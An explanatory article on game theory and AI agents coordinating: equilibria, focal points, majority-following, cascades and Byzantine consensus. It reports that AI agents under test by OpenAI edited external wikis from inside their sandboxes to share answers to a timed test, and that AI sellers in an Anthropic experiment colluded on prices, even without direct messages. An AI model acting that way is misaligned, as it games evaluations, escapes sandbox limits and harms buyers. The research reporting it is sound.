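# Game-theoretic analysis of how interacting AI agents come to a single authoritative decision

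## What counts as a single decision among several agents, and how games represent it

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Most agents today are language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, working through a task over many steps. Several agents often work side by side, and the result for each then depends on what the others do. For example, one agent may have to read a file that another writes, or two may need the same machine at the same hour. Some of this work fails unless every agent acts on the same decision. Game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put into general mathematical form in 1944, is the study of choices that depend on one another in this way. Its models describe several ways a group of agents can reach one decision that all of them act on, as well as conditions under which they continue to decide separately.

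### Common choice, deference and merger

Suppose thirty agents all store their results in the same data format. The files would look the same whether one agent was in charge, the thirty were equals who had fallen into a common habit, or a single system had absorbed the other twenty-nine.

The habit is a case of common choice: every agent picks the same option, though none has authority over the others. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), 24 language-model agents with no leader met in random pairs and tried to match each other's choice from a pool of ten names. With every model except the least advanced, the whole population had settled on one name by the fifteenth round, and populations of 200 agents reached agreement too. The share of agents choosing the most popular option measures this kind of agreement. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) uses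 "consensus" in the same sense, for a population that aligns on one opinion, in its case because each agent tends to follow the majority.

Under deference, one party decides and the others carry out its decision, either because they benefit from doing so or because they are bound to. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) calls an agent to which others have handed their decisions a centre, and the centre together with those others a constituency. A constituency's size includes the centre, so an agent that decides only for itself is a constituency of size 1. An arrangement with several coexisting centres is polycentric. An observer can describe deference by counting the constituencies and their members, for which the share of agents choosing one option is a poor substitute.

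Merger goes further by replacing several agents with one that pursues a combination of their goals. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the open question of when to speak of several interacting AI systems and when to speak of a single composite one. A workable answer from game theory is to count the parties that have their own payoffs and make their own choices. After a merger there is only one such party, even if it runs on many machines.

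With thirty agents and two formats to choose from, the counts might come out as follows.

| Outcome | Agents left | Share on the leading format | Constituencies of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | 30 | 50%, if half use each format | none |
| Common choice | 30 | 100% | none |
| Deference to one centre | 30 | 100% | one, of size 30 |
| Deference to five centres | 30 | 60%, if three centres pick the same format | five, of size 6 |
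| Merger | 1 | 100%, trivially | none |

Common choice and deference to one centre differ only in the last column of the table, and agents may delegate without leaving any record of it. An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing one agent's choice. Under a common choice, an agent that switches format alone is worse off, and the other twenty-nine keep the old format. If the centre of a constituency switches, its members switch too. The distinction is less clear in practice, because agents may copy a prominent neighbour so reliably that it effectively leads them.

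The distinction matters when the format turns out to be faulty. A centre can switch all its agents at once, but agents that share the format only by habit may stay stuck with it, because the first to switch can no longer exchange files with the rest.

### Games and Nash equilibrium

*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on groups of language-model agents and sorts it by the players, the strategies open to each player, the payoffs, and the information each player has. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for an agent, and in experiments researchers often write the payoffs into the agent's instructions. The survey takes autonomy to mean the absence of a central controller. A standard game therefore starts with agents that decide separately, and a single decision has to emerge from their choices.

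*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) defines a finite game as a finite set of players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. The players choose simultaneously and independently. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which randomises over its pure strategies, and its payoff is then the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

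A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. In symbols, where s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except agent i:

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative strategy sᵢ′.

John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Van Damme explains that the concept matters because some agreements have no outside party to enforce them. If all the agents know what such an agreement recommends, and one of them would do better by departing from it, the agreement defeats itself. A Nash equilibrium avoids this problem because no agent can do better by departing from it alone.

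Suppose two agents must exchange data and each choose a format, A or B. Agent 1 works better with A and agent 2 with B. If they choose the same format, the agent that works better with it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they choose different formats, the exchange fails and both get 0. In each cell below, agent 1's payoff comes first.

| | Agent 2 uses A | Agent 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 uses A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
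| **Agent 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

This is a coordination game because the agents do better by making matching choices, so several equilibria exist. Leyton-Brown and Wright's lecture slides, *Game-Theoretic Analysis*, use the same payoffs under the game's traditional name, Battle of the Sexes. Both agents using A is a Nash equilibrium because switching alone would reduce agent 1's payoff from 2 to 0 and agent 2's from 1 to 0. Both using B is an equilibrium for the same reason, with the two agents' payoffs swapped.

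The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent picks its own favourite with probability 2/3. Let p be the probability that agent 2 uses A. Agent 1 then expects a payoff of 2p from A and 1 − p from B, and it is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so p = 1/3. Let q be the probability that agent 1 uses A. Agent 2 expects q from A and 2(1 − q) from B, and these are equal when q = 2/3.

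The agents match only 4 times in 9. They choose A together with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and B together with the same probability. In most of the failures each agent holds to its own format, which happens 4 times in 9. In the rest, 1 time in 9, each gives way to the other. Agent 1's expected payoff is 2/9 × 2 + 2/9 × 1 = 2/3, and agent 2's is the same. Either agent would do better if both always used the other agent's format, since its payoff would then be 1 every time.

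Van Damme prefers John Harsanyi's interpretation, in which the probabilities describe what the other agent cannot foresee. This avoids the seemingly odd idea that an agent decides by rolling dice. Agent 1 may have a definite reason for its choice, but as long as agent 2 cannot see that reason, it faces a 2/3 chance of A.

### What a shared signal is worth

If the two agents watch the same coin toss, they can both use A on heads and both use B on tails. They then match every time, and each has an expected payoff of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. The arrangement is also stable. After heads, agent 2 might prefer tails, but because agent 1 is about to use A, switching to B would reduce agent 2's payoff from 1 to 0.

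This is a correlated equilibrium, an arrangement in which agents base their choices on a shared signal and none gains by ignoring it. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* (Forges and Ray, 2024) describes it as a Nash equilibrium of a larger game, in which a device first sends signals and the agents then choose. Equivalently, a device draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each agent only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, whatever action the device recommends to an agent, following it is at least as good for that agent as any other action, given what the recommendation reveals about the others.

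Keeping the signals partly private can raise the players' payoffs. Forges and Ray retell an example of Aumann's with three actions per player, in which the best Nash equilibrium gives each player 14/3, or about 4.67. A device picks one of three outputs with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the output was the first, and player 2 learns only whether it was the third. When both respond optimally to what they learn, their payoffs are 7 and 2, 6 and 6, or 2 and 7, an average of 5 each. A public coin could not achieve this average, because it can only alternate between Nash equilibria.

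In the data-format game, the coin raises each agent's expected payoff from 2/3 to 1.5. This gain of 5/6 is one measure of the value of a single decision, but it depends on what the agents would have done otherwise. If each agent had insisted on its own format, both would have received 0, and the gain from the coin would have been 1.5 each.

The coin only recommends actions, unlike a mediator, which plays on behalf of the agents that delegate to it. The coin also doesn't guarantee agreement, because ignoring it is another equilibrium if each agent expects the other to ignore it. In laboratory experiments that Forges and Ray review, a large majority of people followed a mediator's recommendations when invited to, but the experimenters found it hard to establish why.

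### Which stable outcome the agents reach

An equilibrium model can rule out some outcomes, such as agent 1 always using A and agent 2 always using B in the data-format game. That outcome is unstable because either agent would gain by switching to the other's format. But the model does not determine whether the agents end up on A, on B or in the mixed equilibrium. This is the problem of equilibrium selection, and it gets worse as the number of options grows. Van Damme reports that almost every game with k pure equilibria has at least k − 1 mixed ones, so a choice among ten formats, with one pure equilibrium for each format, has at least nineteen equilibria.

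Nash's argument for equilibrium began from the premise that a rational prediction should be unique, and van Damme points out that this premise is hard to defend when a game has several equilibria. The problem arises even when the choice looks obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry discusses the game Hi-lo, in which two players get 10 each for matching on one option and 1 each for matching on the other. Matching on either option is a Nash equilibrium, and the definition of Nash equilibrium gives no reason to favour the higher-paying one.

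Theorists have therefore added assumptions. One is payoff dominance, which says that agents choose the equilibrium that is better for all of them. It settles Hi-lo, but it can conflict with risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer for an agent unsure what the others will do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of the Stag Hunt in which two hunters who both go for the stag get 1 each, a hunter who goes for it alone gets −1.2, and a hunter who settles for a hare gets 0 regardless. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other hunter joins in with a probability above 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either animal does better with the hare, although both would prefer to hunt the stag together. Which criterion predicts the outcome may depend on how the agents adjust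 over time. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cites work from the 1990s in which persistent small shocks, such as occasional mistakes, lead a population to the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. It adds that such theories are reference points and do not establish that language models form and revise beliefs as the theories assume.

Neither criterion helps with the data formats. Swapping both the agents and the formats leaves the game unchanged, so a rule based only on payoffs cannot favor A over B. It could single out only the mixed equilibrium, which is the worst of the three for both agents. Something beyond the payoffs has to break the tie, which may be salience. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) represents salience by giving each equilibrium a score for how much it stands out, and the highest-scoring one is the focal point. If A is already the industry's usual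 format, A stands out. Dafoe and colleagues discuss more deliberate means, including communication, commitments that an agent cannot take back, and institutions.

Learning from experience does not reliably lead agents to a good equilibrium. *DICE* (2026) analyses language-model agents that hold private information and play repeatedly. An equilibrium exists under standard assumptions, but that does not determine which one the agents learn to play. If they keep settling on a bad one, their cumulative shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Hao and colleagues likewise list robust equilibrium selection among the field's main gaps. It seems wise to follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's recommendation and treat equilibria as tools for analysis, not as forecasts of what one will observe.

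### How AI agents may differ from people

Economists built most of these models with people and firms in mind. Some of the assumptions fit AI agents better than they fit people, and others fit worse.

Two AI agents may be copies of the same model. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how such copies play one-shot games when they cannot communicate. They told each of thirteen models that its counterpart was the same model, and scored the joint payoff so that 0 matched the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 the best possible outcome. One of their examples resembles the data-format game and has payoffs of 3 and 2. Its mixed equilibrium gives each agent 1.2, while two copies that independently choose the same option get 3 and 2. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games. Several small open-weight models scored below −0.5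 in games that reward choosing different actions, and one scored −0.88 in the Battle of the Sexes.

In the data-format example, identical reasoning can help or hurt coordination. Two copies always match if both follow the rule "take the format that comes first in the alphabet". If both follow the rule "insist on my own format", they never match, and their payoff is 0 instead of the 2/3 they would get by randomising. The worst results came from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they may be a poor guide to the strongest current systems. But even GPT-5.6 Luna captured only about half of the available gain in the Battle of the Sexes.

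Machines can communicate quickly and with few resources, and in the data-format game one message can be enough to settle the choice. If agent 1 announces A and agent 2 believes it, agent 2 does best to use A, and agent 1 then does best to use A as announced. But if both agents can send messages, each has a reason to announce its own favourite first, so they compete over messages instead of formats. Dafoe and colleagues observe that players with conflicting incentives may ignore each other, however much they can communicate.

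Software can also be open to inspection in a way that human minds are not. Dafoe and colleagues mention program equilibrium, a concept for games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. A short program could contain the line "use A if the other program is identical to this one", and the other player could check it. This is a more distant prospect for language models, because a model's code amounts to billions of numbers, and nobody can easily tell from them what the model will do.

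Finally, agents that share a model tend to share its biases, so their errors are correlated. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) had populations of language-model agents coordinate on one of two words. Above a certain population size, every simulation with a given model and pair of words ended on the same word. Like the coin, a shared bias coordinates the agents without a leader or a message, but it always picks the same option. If two agents shared a bias towards A, they would choose A in every round, and agent 1 would always get 2 while agent 2 got 1. Their agreement would also be weak evidence that A is the better format, because thirty copies with the same bias provide little more information than one.

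## How agents settle on one choice by matching and copying one another

A group with no leader can reach a common choice in two ways. Its members may pick the same option on the first attempt because it stands out to all of them, or they may start divided and come to agree over many rounds as each reacts to the others. Language-model agents do both, often without anyone asking them to. How far the agreement spreads depends on how strongly each agent follows the others and how much of the group it can see.

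### Matching at the first attempt

Suppose two agents must each name a whole number from 1 to 100. They cannot communicate, and they win a prize only if they name the same number. If both choose at random, they succeed 1 time in 100. People often do much better, because many of them settle on 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. They work because each player can expect the other to notice them too.

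*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* compares more than 20 models with people who had answered similar questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. It measures agreement as the chance that two participants drawn at random gave the same answer. If six of ten participants say 50 and four say 1, that chance is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or about 47%. When participants were told only to pick an answer, the models matched more often than the people did. The gap narrowed when they were told to coordinate with someone else, and on the Nottingham questions people then matched clearly more often than the models. This suggests that the models' agreement comes more from shared habits than from working out what a partner would choose.

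More reasoning did not help the agents match. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate rationale and then picked the first option on the list. That rule works only if both agents see the list in the same order, and the experimenters had shuffled it. Matching improved substantially when the agents used models from the same family, and also when the agents were asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans.

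Two copies of one model have an extra way to coordinate, since each can predict the other by examining its own reasoning. Sinishaw and colleagues tested such copies in about 53,000 games, rotating the labels on the actions so that a preference for the first-listed option would not count as coordination. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome, a score of 1, in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types. Raising the number of actions from two to ten made little difference.

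Larger groups did much worse. In games between two teams of two or three agents each, eight of the eleven open-weight models scored below the equilibrium benchmark of 0 on coordination, even with only two actions. The best coordination score fell from 0.13 with two actions to below 0 with three. The researchers left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost, so these results provide little evidence about how well frontier models would match in groups.

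Agents also make the same choice when nobody wants them to. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on the same model began work on a computer game at the same time. Each could start its own branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and give it any name. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop", so two agents drawn at random from the 30 had at least a 35% chance of having picked the same name. Anthropic expects less uniformity among deployed agents, which will have different backgrounds and will not all run on its models.

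### Following the majority

When agents start out divided, the outcome depends on how each one responds to the current split. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) measured that response in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*. They gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions, split evenly across the group. At each step, they showed a randomly chosen agent a list of the others' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt did not tell them to agree or offer a reward for agreeing.

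Let m be the majority margin, meaning the share of agents on the first option minus the share on the second. A split of 55 to 45 gives m = 0.1, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, differs from model to model. An agent with β = 0 is equally likely to choose either option, and one with a very large β always joins the majority.

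Take the 55 to 45 split again. With β = 1.5, the next agent chooses the leading option with a probability of about 57%, which is more than its present share, so the lead tends to grow. With β = 0.8 the probability is 54%, and the lead tends to shrink. More generally, count a choice of the first option as 1 and a choice of the second as −1. The next agent's choice then averages P − (1 − P) = tanh(βm), and the margin stops drifting when this average equals the margin that already exists:

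m = tanh(βm).

An even split always satisfies this equation. Near an even split, tanh(βm) is roughly βm, so a small lead grows only if β is above 1. Below that value, every majority eventually fades. Above it, the even split is unstable, and the group moves to one of two lasting majorities, with chance determining which. At β = 1.5, the two majorities are at m ≈ 0.86 and m ≈ −0.86, which means about 93% of the agents end on one option.

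Agents keep moving between the majority and the remaining 7%, so the group can keep a lasting majority without being unanimous. Even when all the others agree, an updating agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β). The expected number of dissenters in a group of N agents is therefore about N × e^(−2β), which falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by analyzing random fluctuations. It is about 2 for a group of 50 and 3.5 for a group of 1,000. Above the threshold, the time needed to reach unanimity grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so a large group will in practice never be unanimous.

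For most models, β also fell as the group grew, while the threshold rose. The two cross at the critical group size, which was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the experiment. The researchers compared these figures with the limit of roughly 200 that anthropologists propose for informal human groups. In one simulation, 150 Llama 3 70B agents split into separate groups whenever they failed to agree, and stopped splitting only when the groups were small enough to agree.

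These models date from 2023 and 2024, and a 2026 reanalysis, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, suggests that the limit had more to do with how well they read the list of opinions than with social behaviour. It repeats the measurement with the same prompt on six models. All six recognised a 75–25 majority at every group size, but the weaker ones had trouble with a narrow majority in a long list. When the prompt also gave GPT-4o the totals for each opinion, its β stopped falling and the limit disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 counted perfectly without the totals and had no critical size. Adding the totals also made the prompt longer, which could have affected the result, but a separate test that only required models to name the more common opinion pointed to the same explanation.

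However, the reanalysis defines the limit more loosely, as the group size at which β falls below 1 and no majority lasts. The original study defined it as the size at which unanimity becomes unreachable. This is one reason the reanalysis puts GPT-4o's limit at about 900 agents rather than 80. It lists DeepSeek's chat model as having no limit because that model's β stays near 1.9 at every group size. By the formula above, a β of 1.9 keeps about 97% of a group of any size on one option, but unanimity becomes unlikely beyond about 45 agents. A 97% majority is enough for some tasks, such as choosing a naming style, but not for others, such as agreeing on a shared password.

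The setting is also very simple, since the agents had no correct answer to find and nothing depended on their choice. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo as saying the results show only that a basic ingredient of cooperation is in place.

### Naming games and the effect of group size

Agents in a naming game are rewarded for matching. In each round, two agents drawn at random each choose a word from a shared pool, and both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ. Each agent remembers only its own last five meetings and never sees the group as a whole. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (PNAS, August 2026) covers four models and eleven pairs of words. To study large populations, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible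 set of memories. They then simulated agents that followed those probabilities and checked the results against direct runs of the models.

Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. Sometimes it amplified them, so that a mild individual leaning became a near-certain group outcome. Sometimes it created a preference where there had been none. GPT-4o agents had no initial leaning between "White" and "African", but of the runs that reached agreement, 63% ended on "African" in the smallest of four populations and 100% in the largest. Interaction also reversed some preferences. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

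Agents with no initial preference can still produce a biased group. An agent with an empty memory may pick either word equally often, yet be quicker to adopt one of them after a successful match. In a small group, a few lucky early matches can outweigh this difference and lead the group to settle on either word. In a large group, luck averages out and this small difference decides the result every time.

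The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Which word would win was just as hard to predict. When the choice was between "her" and "his", individual agents from all four models had nearly the same tendencies, but populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". A developer who tests a single agent, or even a group of twenty, therefore cannot safely predict what a thousand agents will choose.

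Larger populations in the naming game still reached full agreement in most cases, unlike the large groups in the majority-following experiments. This is probably because a naming-game agent considers five recent meetings however big the population is, while a majority-following agent has to read a list that grows with the group. However, large Llama populations often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" and between "less" and "more".

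### Agreement through what others leave in view

Outside the laboratory, agents usually see only what earlier agents left in a shared place, rather than a complete list of the others' choices. In June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their sandboxes, the isolated environments they ran in. They used the wikis to pass one another questions and answers from a timed test, although each agent lasted only an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied 1,201 usernames from the complete public record of these edits, which also shows what each agent could have seen before writing.

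The agents copied what they saw roughly in proportion to how often it appeared. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. A page that made up a fifth of the list of recent edits was chosen by about a fifth of the agents choosing a page. The same held for wording, such as whether to call the fourth round of the test "R4" or "#4". When one form was more common on the page an agent was writing on and another was more common in recent edits elsewhere, the agent used the page's form 72% of the time.

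As a result, conventions were consistent within each page but differed between pages. The majority-following model helps to explain why no single convention took over. In that model, a majority sustains itself only if agents respond to it more than proportionally (β > 1). On the wiki, the corresponding slopes were between 0.79 and 0.94, so copying alone would let any majority fade slowly towards the agents' own habits. But agents typically stopped writing on a page about an hour after its first edit, too soon for its convention to fade, so the first agents to write there largely decided how the others would write.

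Public traces can also support agreements that would be hard to keep in a single round. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought a product at the same wholesale price (10 in one run) and each tried to maximise its own profit. Suppose buyers go to the cheapest seller and three sellers all charge 16. Each serves a third of the buyers and earns 2 per buyer in the market. A seller that slightly undercut the others could take the whole market and earn almost 6 per buyer. In a single round, every seller therefore has a reason to undercut, and prices fall to about the wholesale level.

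Repeated rounds change this calculation if the sellers can see one another's prices. A seller that cuts its price earns almost 6 once, but the others can match the cut in the next round, and if prices then fall to 10, nobody earns anything. A seller that keeps its price at 16 earns as much after three rounds and more after that. With eight sellers the agreement is harder to keep, because each earns only 0.75 per round and needs eight rounds to earn 6.

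AI sellers with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings. Equal prices alone do not prove collusion, since sellers that compete prices down to cost also end up charging the same amount. Anthropic nevertheless counts the price matching without direct messages as collusion. If that is right, banning messages between agents would not stop them from settling on a price together.

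### Copying when agents are unsure of the answer

Agents may copy one another even when they gain nothing by matching, because another agent's choice can reveal that agent's information. Suppose thirty agents decide in turn whether a program's fault lies in part X or part Y, and each gains only from being right. Both parts are equally likely at the start. Each agent runs its own test, which is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier agents' verdicts but not their test results.

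The first agent reports what its test found. If the second agent's test disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and we can suppose that the agent then trusts its own test. Now suppose the first two agents both said X and the third agent's test points to Y. The third agent has two results in favour of X and one against, so the probability of X is

(0.7² × 0.3)/(0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.147/0.21 = 70%.

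The third agent does best to say X whatever its own test found. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing new from the third's verdict and is in the same position, so it says X too, as does every later agent. This is an information cascade, which Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch modelled in 1992. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) surveys later work.

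The first two tests are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. With probability 0.42 they disagree and cancel out, and the next two agents start over. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. If agents with balanced evidence toss a coin instead of trusting their own test, the figure rises to about 25%. Adding more agents hardly helps, because a cascade has almost always begun by the tenth agent.

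If the agents voted independently and the majority decided, extra agents would make a large difference.

| How the group decides | Chance of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 30% |
| Majority of 3 independent votes | 22% |
| Majority of 5 independent votes | 16% |
| Majority of 11 independent votes | 8% |
| Majority of 21 independent votes | 3% |
| Cascade, for any long sequence of agents | 16% |

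A sequence of a thousand agents is thus about as reliable as five independent voters. No agent makes a mistake in the game-theoretic sense, since each does the best it can with what it sees, but later agents lose out because they never learn what the earlier ones found. Voting is better only to the extent that the votes are independent. Copies of one model share errors, which reduces that independence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents that discuss a question before voting may conform to an early consensus.

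Experiments have produced conflicting results on how readily language models enter a cascade. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), agents gave too much weight to private signals that contradicted what they already believed, so they needed stronger evidence from others than an ideal reasoner would before they ignored their own signal. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for agents that judged applications in sequence. Agents using models of at least 70 billion parameters agreed over 99.9% of the time, and later agents corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. One difference is that these agents read their predecessors' arguments, and the position paper suggests that larger models write arguments that are harder to contradict.

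In the largest test, agents exchanged no arguments and saw at most a count of one another's recommendations. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted Music Lab, a well-known experiment on people. They had 168,480 agents, drawn from 13 models, choose among 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some agents worked without knowing what others had done. The rest were divided into several parallel populations, and each agent could see a running count of its own population's recommendations.

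When agents saw the counts, their recommendations moved away from what independent agents chose, and parallel populations of the same model ended up with different favourites. When the songs also appeared in order of popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later success better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models. The distortion was on average about four times as large as among people, and about nine times as large when the order was random. In 15 of 16 human populations, later choices moved closer to the songs' independent appeal, while the models' choices did not move consistently in either direction.

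The comparison with people is rough, because the human participants listened to songs and the agents read lyrics. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility on such simple tasks to fall further as models improve, but they found that a less susceptible model still did not reliably correct itself. They add that their agents could not talk to one another, and that persuasion or incentives might strengthen cascades.

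Other work suggests that agents copy without checking whether copying improves their payoff. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language-model agents copied more often than people did, but how much an agent copied correlated only weakly with its payoff (0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two kinds of statistical learning agent). The number of others making a choice can matter as well as their share. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but did so far more often when 20 of 100 had. A model that depends only on the majority margin, like the one above, would predict the same behavior in both cases.

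Letting agents talk does not necessarily bring their private knowledge into the decision. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option, but facts that only one agent held were decisive for the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. Four agents voting by coin toss would do so 31% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups failed because members either did not mention what only they knew or gave way once a consensus had formed.

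### Whether a common choice has authority

One might object that matching and copying do not produce a proper decision, because nobody decides for the group and no agent is obliged to keep to the choice.

A habit can be harder to break than the objection suggests. Suppose each of the thirty agents in the file-format example exchanges files with all the others, earning 1 from every partner that shares its format if the format is A and 2 if it is B. Everyone currently uses A. An agent that moves to B alone sees its earnings fall from 29 to 0. It gains by moving only if at least ten others have already moved, because 10 × 2 is more than 19 × 1. If eleven agents move together, the rest gain by following, but if only ten move, each of them would earn more by returning to A. Every agent would be better off if all used B, yet none gains by switching alone. In this sense A binds them as a rule would,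 although the only penalty for breaking it is the loss of partners.

Agents can stay locked into a choice even when no payoff rewards matching. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a built-in preference h to the majority-following rule, which becomes P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]. With β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, an agent facing an even split chooses its preferred option about 57% of the time. But if most of the group starts on the other option, about 88% of agents can stay there for a long time. At this β, h must exceed about 0.14 to reliably pull the group back to the preferred option. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, more than 60% of roughly 100 pairs of opinions fell in the range where lock-in is possible.

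The same researchers showed how outsiders can exploit this. They added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, then removed them once the group had changed sides. The 50 stayed on the new side, although none of them remembered the added agents. On a different topic, where the model's own preference was much stronger, even 225 such agents could not produce a lasting change.

However, agents may conform to a choice without accepting it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes discussions in groups of 10 to 40 agents, where 80% of the agents had instructions to oppose a policy privately. Between 55% and 65% conformed in public. The agents also had instructions to fit in, so the experiment shows that a false consensus can occur, but not how often it would occur without those instructions. Such a consensus may collapse as soon as a few agents say what they think.

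The objection is stronger when circumstances change. A convention on file formats does not settle which agent may use a shared machine at noon, so the agents have to converge again on each new question. Even the eleven agents that could tip the group to format B would first have to agree among themselves. The choice also never becomes final. With a β of 1.5, about 7% of the agents are using the other option at any time, and an agent that sees only its neighbours cannot tell whether the rest have settled. Formal agreement protocols solve that last problem with explicit rules for when a choice counts as decided.

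## Reaching agreement by protocol when agents may cheat

An agreement protocol is a fixed set of rules by which agents exchange messages and then each record a decision they cannot revise. Computer scientists call this task consensus. In *Rational Consensus*, Halpern and Vilaça (2020) list the requirements for agents that each start with a preferred option. Agreement means no two working agents decide differently. Validity means the chosen option is one that some agent preferred at the start, so the agents cannot always choose the same option regardless of their preferences. Termination means every working agent eventually decides.

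### Agreement when some agents are Byzantine

Consensus is easy if every agent follows the rules and every message arrives. Each agent sends its preference to all the others, then picks the most common one, with ties going to option A. Byzantine agents make consensus harder because they may behave arbitrarily, including by trying to prevent agreement. A Byzantine agent can tell half the group that it prefers option A and the other half that it prefers option B, so the honest agents count different votes.

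Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, proved that a group needs at least 3B + 1 members to guarantee agreement when B of them are Byzantine. A group of thirty can therefore tolerate nine. The proof concerns a single step, in which one agent sends its value to the rest. The step works if all the honest receivers adopt the same value and, when the sender is honest, that value is the one it sent. If the step works, every agent can take a turn as sender, and all the honest agents will count the same votes.

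Four agents can reach agreement even if one is Byzantine. Agent 1 sends its preferred format to agents 2, 3 and 4. Each of them tells the other two what it received, then adopts the majority among its three reports. Suppose agent 1 sends A and agent 4 is Byzantine. Agent 2 then has an A from agent 1, an A from agent 3 and perhaps a B from agent 4, so it adopts A, and agent 3 does the same. Suppose instead that agent 1 is Byzantine and sends A to agents 2 and 3 but B to agent 4. The three receivers honestly relay what they received, so each has two As and one B, and all adopt A.

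With three agents there is no such majority. Suppose agent 2 receives format A from agent 1, but agent 3 reports that it received B. If agent 1 is honest and agent 3 is lying, agent 2 must adopt A. Agent 2 would see the same messages if agent 1 had sent them different formats, so it has to adopt A in that case too. But in that case agent 3 has to adopt B by the same reasoning, and the two honest agents disagree.

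The argument extends to larger groups. If nine agents could tolerate three Byzantine members, then three agents could tolerate one by each simulating three of the nine, which is impossible.

The bound holds only if agents can misreport what others told them. If every message carries an unforgeable signature, agent 3 cannot fake a B from agent 1. If agent 1 signs both an A and a B, the receivers can compare the two messages and fall back on a default. Lamport and colleagues showed that signatures make agreement possible with any number of Byzantine agents.

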